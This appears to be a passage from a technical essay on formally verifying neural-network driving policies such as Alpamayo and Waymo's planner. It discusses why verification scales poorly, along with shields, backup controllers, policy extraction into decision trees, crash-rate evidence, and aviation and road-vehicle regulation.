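The computation needed for verification can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs that the bounds leave undecided. For a single fixed image, the verifier can run the network once, which leaves no ReLU undecided. A wider input region allows more ReLUs to switch between active and inactive. Large transformers usually use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, and splitting a neuron's range doesn't make a smooth function exactly linear. Splitting can still tighten the bounds, but the search may never end.

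When the input region is split up, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary. Halving the range of every colour value in Alpamayo's images once would give $2^{8,800,000}$ pieces. A mathematical model of the cameras, if one existed, would reduce the inputs to the variables of the scene, but a street scene has many variables. Twenty road users, each with two coordinates, a heading and a speed, have 80 variables, and halving each range once gives about $10^{24}$ pieces.

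Alpamayo's written reasoning adds another source of cases. If the network could write either of two tokens at 20 places in the text, depending on which image from the region it receives, there would be about a million possible texts. The action expert reads the text, so the verifier would have to bound the path for each text or find a way to treat many of them together.

Other road users also multiply the cases to check if the verifier considers their choices one by one. In the competition's cruise-control problem, the car ahead always brakes at the same commanded rate. If it could brake, coast or accelerate in each of the 50 control periods, there would be $3^{50}$ sequences, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. The models that Baniodeh and colleagues trained predict eight road users together. Three choices for each would give 6,561 combinations at a single moment.

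A tool can avoid this growth by allowing any acceleration within a range, but then its sets become very wide. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 2 could be 56 to 175 metres further along the road after five seconds. Unless the tool keeps track of how the car behind reacts to each possibility, the two cars' computed sets soon overlap and the proof fails. The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues avoids computing these sets by reasoning about braking distances, but it covers only one car ahead in a single lane.

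The specification would also need limits on what other road users may do, because no policy can always avoid a driver trying to hit the car. For two cars in one lane, a limit on braking may be enough. At a junction, someone has to decide whether the proof should cover a cyclist who ignores a red light.

### What loosens the bounds

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, mainly weakens the bounds. It replaces each token's values with a weighted average of values from other tokens, and the network computes the weights from the tokens. Both the weights and the values therefore vary with the input, so the verifier has to bound their products.

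For example, suppose two image patches both indicate a gap of 10 metres. The network averages them with weights that add up to 1, but the verifier knows only that each weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. The true average is always 10. Interval bounds treat the weights as independent, so they allow anything from

$$0.3 \cdot 10 + 0.3 \cdot 10 = 6 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.7 \cdot 10 + 0.7 \cdot 10 = 14.$$

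Better methods can use the fact that the weights add up to 1, but some error usually remains and passes into the next layer. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports 36 transformer blocks in the language part of Alpamayo 1.

The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of tokens, which is steep but not exponential. *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example of 160 tokens per image, so 16 images would make 2,560. If each token can draw on itself and all earlier ones, every attention calculation has about 3.3 million weights to bound.

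The action expert adds a loop inside each decision. In NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super, it refines the noise in ten steps, each starting from the previous result. This resembles a closed loop with ten control periods, and a verifier can lose the dependencies between variables in the same way. The starting noise is another input, made up of 128 numbers that can in principle take any value. A proof could cover a limited range of noise, but there would be some probability of a draw falling outside it. Always starting from the same noise would remove this problem, though it might make the driving worse.

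Memory also makes the outer loop harder to verify. A policy that uses five seconds of history, as Waymo's research models do, reacts to where the cars were as well as where they are. The verifier has to keep the past states consistent with the present one, or its sets will include histories that could not have led to the present state.

A longer time horizon and a higher control frequency both mean more steps, and each step can add error. A 20-minute trip at ten decisions per second has 12,000 steps, compared with 50 in the cruise-control problem and 500 in CartPole. If the computed set became just 1% wider at every step, it would be 1.6 times as wide after 50 steps, 145 times after 500 and about $10^{52}$ times after 12,000. This can happen even if the number of cases stays the same. Strong enough feedback can keep the width bounded. With a certificate function, the proof would not depend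 on the horizon, but someone has to find one that works for traffic.

Deciding less often would reduce the number of steps, as it did for the braking car with a camera, but the car would react later. Computing time is a separate delay, which the closed-loop equations in this field often set to zero. A car at 30 metres per second travels about three metres in 99 milliseconds. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, describes an object appearing from behind a parked car as a case where milliseconds matter.

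### Ways to make the problem smaller

A compositional proof splits the system into parts. For example, it could show that the planner is safe as long as perception reports every road user's position to within half a metre. The planner's input region then consists of positions and speeds instead of pixels, so an engineer can say what the region means. However, the guarantee holds only if perception is that accurate, which has to be established separately. The lane-keeping proof by Hsieh and colleagues depends on a similar condition, which their perception network did not always meet.

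The cut also has to be made where little information passes through. Alpamayo's text is not such a place. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the action expert draws on values stored by the corresponding layer of the language model, for images as well as text. So even a proof that the text always names the right decision would not establish that the path follows it. Waymo's encoder passes on both a list of objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, so a proof that covered only the objects would miss part of the planner's input.

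The driver-assistance company comma.ai has built a narrower connection. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe a steering policy in which a vision network feeds a small transformer. They add noise during training to limit the vision network's output to roughly 700 bits, which is meant to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the simulator. The narrow connection might also help a verifier, but the verifier would still have to reason about sets of messages rather than check them one by one, because 700 bits allow $2^{700}$ messages.

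Abstraction replaces the network with a simpler one that allows at least the same outputs. A safety proof for the simpler network also holds for the original, but the method is incomplete because the simpler network may violate a property that the original satisfies. Rounding the inputs to a grid is a cruder form of abstraction. It made the ACAS Xu analysis much faster, but the proof covers only the rounded system, and a grid is practical only for a handful of inputs.

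Developers of driving policies already simplify their networks for speed. *Alpamayo-R1* describes an encoder that represents the images from all cameras at one moment with 288 tokens, regardless of the number of cameras, and another method that uses up to 20 times fewer tokens without lowering driving scores. A 20-fold reduction in tokens reduces the number of attention weights 400-fold. The simplified network is smaller to analyse, but verifying it doesn't prove anything about the larger one.

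In distillation, a large network trains a small one to imitate it. If the small network then drives the car, a proof about it applies in full to the driving policy, though the small network may drive worse than the large one. NVIDIA's scores suggest that a moderate reduction in size lowers driving quality only slightly. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in a closed-loop simulation of 913 scenes, and its much smaller predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, scored 1.37 ± 0.10. On recorded drives, the best of six predicted paths was off by an average of 0.911 metres for the large model and 0.916 for the small one. However, the small model was not distilled from the large one, so these scores don't measure the effect of distillation.

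The reduction would have to go much further for today's verifiers. The smallest model in *Alpamayo-R1*'s scaling tests has 0.5 billion parameters, almost 40,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Waymo's smallest research planner has about 70 times as many. But Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in simulated driving fell steadily as they used more computation to train larger models, so a planner that small probably drives worse. In their simulations, the planner draws 128 random paths at each step and picks one that is close to the others and makes good progress. A proof about the car would have to cover this selection too.

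Distillation does not make a policy safe either. The ACAS Xu networks are small copies of a large table, and Bak and Tran still found collisions.

Probabilistic guarantees avoid most of the difficulty with size, because they only require running the network. Conformal prediction, which the tool NNV uses for its largest networks, works roughly like this:

1. Draw 999 random inputs and measure the error in the network's output for each.
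2. Take the largest of these errors as the bound.
3. The error for a new input from the same distribution then stays within the bound with a probability of at least 99.9%.

This holds for a network of any size. But 99.9% per decision allows 36 exceptions an hour at ten decisions per second. Lowering that limit to one exception in a billion decisions would take about a billion runs. A thousand computers could finish these in little more than a day, at 99 milliseconds per run. The main obstacle is drawing inputs that represent future traffic, including situations nobody has recorded.

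The method also does not guarantee that no bad input exists. Random sampling can easily miss inputs that a targeted search finds, which probably explains NNV's contradicted proofs in VNN-COMP 2025.

### The evidence that developers offer instead

Waymo's main public evidence is its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, from about 58 expected with human drivers to about three. The difference is large even allowing for chance in such a small count.

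Such comparisons depend on how the analysts calculate the human rate. Waymo uses police records from the same cities, leaves out freeways and adjusts for the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of crashes that nobody reports to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did its own study of four cities. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of them per mile than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

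A crash rate is an average over the situations the cars met, whereas a proof covers every situation in a stated region, including those that have never occurred. Suppose some arrangement of roadworks turns up once in 100 million miles and the car always crashes there. Waymo's record would contain about three such crashes among some 180 with injuries, and the overall rate would still look excellent. An attempt to prove the car safe around roadworks would fail, and a complete verifier would return the arrangement as a counterexample.

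In other ways, the crash rate covers more than a proof does. It includes the effects of dirty sensors, worn brakes, software faults outside the network and the real behaviour of other drivers, whether or not anyone modelled them. The verified racing car that crashed in a hallway with shiny surfaces shows how much unmodelled conditions can matter. The rate also includes crashes that no policy could have prevented, since Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions between vehicles.

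The record also describes only the software that drove those miles, so a new version needs many more miles before its own crash rate is known with any precision. To show with 95% confidence that serious crashes occur less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. A proof also has to be repeated after every change to the network, but engineers can do that before the new version drives on the road.

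Developers therefore rely on simulation for new versions, and the results depend heavily on the kind of test. Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only on recorded drives with one trained in a learned simulator. The policy trained on recordings was slightly better at predicting human driving in recorded drives, but it passed only 5 of 24 closed-loop tests of returning to the lane centre, while the simulator-trained policy passed all 24. Baniodeh and colleagues found that prediction and closed-loop driving improved together, but they varied only the scale of one design, not how it learned. Both studies tested a finite set of scenes.

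Waymo (2026) rejects designs that go straight from pixels to steering commands and describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving network proposes. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. A path checker should be easier to verify than a network that produces paths, because the checker's input can be a short list of positions and speeds. But Waymo's checker is also based on AI, and any proof about it would depend on whether that list matches the road.

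## What a verified network could replace in a symbolic layer

Waymo's path checker keeps one safety decision outside the driving network, much as a symbolic layer does. To do without such a program, an engineer has to show that a proof about the network can give the same guarantee. The argument needs four premises:

1. Someone can state the requirement in quantities that the proof can refer to, such as distances and speeds.
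2. A verifier can decide whether the network meets the requirement.
3. The models of the vehicle and its surroundings are close enough to reality.
4. Engineers can redo the proof whenever they retrain the network.

If all four conditions hold, the network meets the requirement without a separate program to enforce it. "Keep a safe distance" and "give way to an emergency vehicle" are both ordinary traffic rules, but they differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

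### Keeping a safe distance

This rule is easy to state because the braking condition from the first section depends only on the gap, the closing speed, the braking power and the time between decisions. Teuber and colleagues' verifier took at most five minutes to check a small cruise-control network against a condition of this kind.

The model of the car is the weak point. On ice, a car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 112.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, six times as far as in the earlier example. A proof that covers the worst road would require the car to keep that gap in all weather. The alternative is to give the network an estimate of the road's grip, but the proof then depends on that estimate.

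After retraining, only the check of the network has to run again. The proof about the physics stays valid because the control envelope does not depend on the network's weights. The whole argument works for a small network with numerical inputs, provided the assumptions about the brakes and the car ahead are right, but no current verifier can complete the network check for a driving policy with billions of parameters.

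### Giving way to an emergency vehicle

Suppose a perception network tells a planning network whether an ambulance with flashing lights is approaching from behind ($e = 1$ if so) and how far away it is ($d$). An ambulance that gains 10 metres per second covers 100 metres in ten seconds, so one version of the rule is

$$e = 1 \ \text{ and } \ d \le 100 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the car has left the lane within 10 seconds.}$$

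A closed-loop tool could check this for a small planner on an empty road. But the rule needs exceptions. The car should not swerve into a cyclist, and whether it may cross a red light to make room depends on local law. A report from the NII Shonan Meeting, a research workshop, lists constructing formal specifications for learning-based systems as an open problem. The proof would also need a model of other drivers, who may move into the same space at the same time.

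The flag $e$ is harder to handle because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show an ambulance, so the proof can refer only to the perception network's output. The safe-distance rule has a similar problem when a camera measures the gap, but the controller can allow for a bounded error by braking a little earlier, and a yes-or-no output has no such margin. The designers can lower the confidence threshold at which the perception network reports an ambulance, but this produces false alarms and still doesn't guarantee that the network never misses one.

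### The same test for a symbolic layer

The kind of agent that Dennis and colleagues verify would have a belief "ambulance behind" and a plan "pull over". A model checker could prove that the agent selects the plan whenever it holds the belief. This property is easy to state, the search is finite, and the proof needs no detailed model of the road.

As with the cruise-control agent, however, the theorem covers only the choice. It holds even if the perception network misses one ambulance in 50 or the steering controller fails to carry out the order to pull over.

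A verifier can prove the same kind of theorem about a planning network that receives the same flag, by setting $e$ to 1 and checking that the network always commands a move to the side. For this rule, neither proof establishes more than the other about real ambulances. For the safe-distance rule, a closed-loop proof about the network establishes more than a proof about an agent's beliefs, because it includes the car's motion.

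Retraining the perception network leaves the symbolic layer's rules and proof unchanged, but it can still change the car's behaviour, for better or worse, because the new network may set the belief "ambulance behind" in different situations. The symbolic layer's advantage on retraining may therefore be smaller than it appears.

### What explicit rules offer besides a proof

Defenders of symbolic layers can reply that these layers are useful for more than proofs, because people can read explicit rules, use them to explain a decision, and change them.

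Reading a symbolic layer's rules helps reviewers find behaviour that nobody asked for. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, point out that formal methods traditionally assume that a system's design determines what it does, but the design of a learning system determines how it learns, not what it learns. A proof about a network covers only the properties someone wrote down, whereas a reviewer reading a program may notice a strange rule that none of those properties covers. Ordinary software tests don't fill this gap. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that engineers usually measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. In a neural network, a single test exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage.

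With a symbolic layer, an accident investigator could look up which beliefs the agent held and which plan it chose. A verified network offers less explanation, because a proof that allows both braking and changing lanes in some situation doesn't show why the network changed lanes.

A symbolic layer is also easier to change. If a new law required cars to react to ambulances at 150 metres instead of 100, a programmer could edit one number and run the model checker again. A network might need retraining on new data, which could alter unrelated behaviour.

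These advantages seem real but smaller than they first appear. A program with hundreds of interacting plans is hard to read, and an explanation in terms of beliefs does not cover what happens inside the perception network. The log would show that the agent lacked the belief "ambulance behind", but not why.

Engineers can also keep explicit rules without the symbolic layer. A control envelope is a short, readable rule that they can inspect and edit, and it serves as the network's specification instead of running in the car. The network still has to be retrained if it violates an edited envelope. Its choices within the envelope also remain unexplained.

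### Shields

If a network is too large to verify, a small program called a shield can enforce a safety rule while the system runs. Alshiekh and colleagues brought this idea into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the action the agent picks only if it is unsafe.

A tool computes the shield in advance from a simplified model of the environment. It marks all forbidden states, then repeatedly marks any state in which every action could lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

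For example, suppose a car approaches a wall on a road divided into cells. Every second it can accelerate by one cell per second, keep its speed or brake by one cell per second, and it then moves at the new speed. The car is five cells from the wall and its speed is 2. If it accelerates, it will be two cells from the wall with a speed of 3. It won't have crashed yet, but even if it brakes next, it will move two more cells and hit the wall. The shield therefore removes "accelerate" and allows the other two actions.

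The network plays no part in this computation, so its size does not matter. But engineers have to trust the simplified model, the sensors and the program that implements the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. They also assume that someone has already built a suitable abstraction of it.

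*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this step for grid worlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. A single command turns the simulator into a model for PRISM, the tool also used to analyse the taxiing network, so the user never has to write or inspect the model. The shield is ready before training starts. In one test, an agent has to cross slippery ground without falling into lava. In another, it has to escape an adversary, and the shield assumes that the adversary always makes the worst possible move for the agent. The method works because the simulator's code defines the whole environment. For a street, someone would have to build the model and show that it fits the real street.

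A shield is a small symbolic layer. It only blocks choices, so it can be much simpler than a program that makes them. To enforce the ambulance rule, it needs the same flag from the perception network that every other design needs.

### Backup controllers

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, adds a complete second controller. An advanced controller, which doesn't have to be verified, normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system and switches to a simple, verified backup before the system leaves the region in which the backup can keep it safe. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that a simpler secondary controller can stabilise.

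For a car that follows another, the backup can be full braking. The decision module has to switch to it whenever the braking rule from the first section requires it. Engineers can prove before the car drives that the network always obeys this rule, or have a program check every decision against the rule during driving. The check works for a network of any size, but the car has to run an extra program, and it will brake often if the network often triggers the backup.

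Full braking is a poor backup for the ambulance rule, because a car that stops in its lane blocks the ambulance. A suitable backup would have to find a free space and steer into it. That would require handling much of the traffic around the car, so the backup would no longer be simple to verify.

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. While the system runs, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety, and the decision module checks it. If the sequence fails, the system can still use the last one that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. Safety then relies on the correctness of the decision module and its model of the plant instead of the backup, and each check has to finish before the next command is due.

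Direct verification and a backup can also complement each other. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision avoidance demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace and its partners. A neural network and a conventional backup each plan a way around an intruder. A separate program predicts where each plan would take the aircraft and selects one. The team also tried the system with a deliberately defective network.

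Cofer and two colleagues analysed a Boeing collision avoidance network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Verification can reveal such a fault early enough to retrain the network, while a backup can limit the harm it causes in flight.

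### Decision trees extracted from networks

A decision tree chooses an action by asking a series of questions, such as "is the gap below 20 metres?" In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani and colleagues presented VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a network. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, describes the steps:

1. Let the current tree control the system and record the states it reaches.
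2. Ask the network what it would have done in each of these states, and add the answers to a growing data set.
3. Draw a training sample from the data set, giving each state $s$ the weight $V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$.
4. Train a new tree on the sample, and repeat.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree. In the weight, $V(s)$ is the total reward that the network can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the total if it first takes action $a$. The weight is therefore how much reward the worst action in that state would lose. If the worst action loses 100 points close to the car ahead and 1 point on an empty road, VIPER draws the first state 100 times as often.

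The tree then controls the system, and the network is used only to train the tree. A proof about the tree does not apply to the network. Trees are easier to analyse because each path of questions leads to one action for one box of states, and there are no layers through which errors can build up.

A decision tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate a curved rule with steps. For example, suppose a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, decides whether to brake every tenth of a second, and has closing speeds up to 20 metres per second. A tree that divides the speeds into 20 equal bands and never brakes too late will sometimes brake more than 3 metres too early. Reducing this error to half a metre takes about 137 bands.

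Large trees also lose some of the benefit of explicit rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER can produce trees with too many nodes for people to trace the decisions themselves. It also notes that VIPER handles only discrete actions, such as "brake" or "coast". To be understandable, a tree must also test meaningful quantities. A tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would be no easier to understand than the network, so a car with cameras would still need a perception network to supply the tree's inputs.

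### Proofs and approvals after retraining

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. Retraining to correct a single fault can change all of them, so engineers have to prove every property again. This takes minutes to hours for the small controllers in this field, and the time can vary between versions because it depends on how many neurons the bounds leave undecided.

The old proof would still apply if it had a margin and retraining changed the outputs by less than that margin. But the engineers would have to compare the old and new networks and show that this holds for every input in the region, which may be harder than repeating the original proof.

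Aviation guidance is at least as strict. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets objectives for companies that seek approval. EASA does not accept networks that continue to learn in operation. If a company trains an existing network further for a related task, it must again meet all 15 of the main objectives for training and testing and all 11 for putting the network on its final computer.

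A company has less to repeat if it moves an approved network to a new computer without changing the weights. Its earlier results for the trained network still count, but all 11 objectives for the implementation apply again, including checking that the network is stable and robust as it runs on the new computer. This check matters because a network can behave differently on different computers, as did the networks that Szász and colleagues built to fool verifiers, which worked on some computers and failed on others.

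### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA does not require a formal proof. In its 2024 paper, it calls formal methods "promising" for showing that a network is robust, but says they are limited to local evaluations, such as small changes around single inputs. This assessment is fair for large image networks but too pessimistic for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, for which tools prove properties of whole regions of inputs. EASA also suggests using solvers to find inputs that cause the network to make errors, which the developers can then add to the training data.

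The paper asks for "generalisation bounds" as well, which limit how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. One classical bound on this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ the accepted probability that the bound fails, and $d$ a measure of how flexible the type of network is. If $d$ were equal to the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network, about 13,000, it would take some 1.6 billion examples to bring the bound down to one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. A proof about an input region needs no data at all, although it covers only the stated property.

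EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods in a joint project, ForMuLA, and published their report in April 2023. According to EASA, formal methods can help to show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, but the tools need to scale better. The test case was a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) covers the same kind of network and reduces properties of all inputs to a representative set of local checks that existing tools can handle. Such a network informs maintenance crews on the ground, so the project did not test whether a proof would be enough for a network that steers an aircraft. EASA says that MLEAP, a research project of its own that was already under way and used ForMuLA's results, chose ACAS Xu as one of its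 three test cases.

Authorities grade aviation software by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). As Bezzecchi and colleagues report, EASA will initially accept machine learning only below levels A and B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects instead. It agreed with Collins on how to approve a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision. Industry and regulators are also drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, whose first version covers only levels C and D. SAE International (2025), one of the two bodies behind it, aimed to publish it in June 2026.

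In 2023, Cofer argued that even level A should be open to networks with a few numerical inputs in known ranges, if the developers can rule out unintended behaviour, for example by formal methods. He excluded networks that process images. His proposal matches what verifiers can do, but neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft standard goes that far.

The FAA's view of the draft standard could favour direct verification. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished system. A proof about the final weights is evidence about the finished system, however the developers trained the network.

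The rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it published a draft third issue of its concept paper, which was open for comment until August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many controllers, and to systems that work with little or no human supervision. It also adds symbolic AI, so a symbolic layer would fall under the guidance too. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not specified which tools or methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. A company could therefore offer a proof, but it would have to persuade the agency of the proof's value.

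### What road-vehicle authorities ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after release. They must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can handle the whole driving task. According to a March 2026 session report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the draft rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

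A proof could support one part of such a safety case, for example the claim that the planner keeps a safe distance if perception is accurate. The manufacturer would still need other evidence that perception is accurate. The rules also require simulators and other test environments to meet credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports. A verifier could help with this. Prebet and colleagues found mismatches between a highway driving simulator and its written specification while preparing their proofs.

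National rules may become more specific. China, which led the work of drafting the core of the global regulation, is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will cover Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need that help within their operating area.
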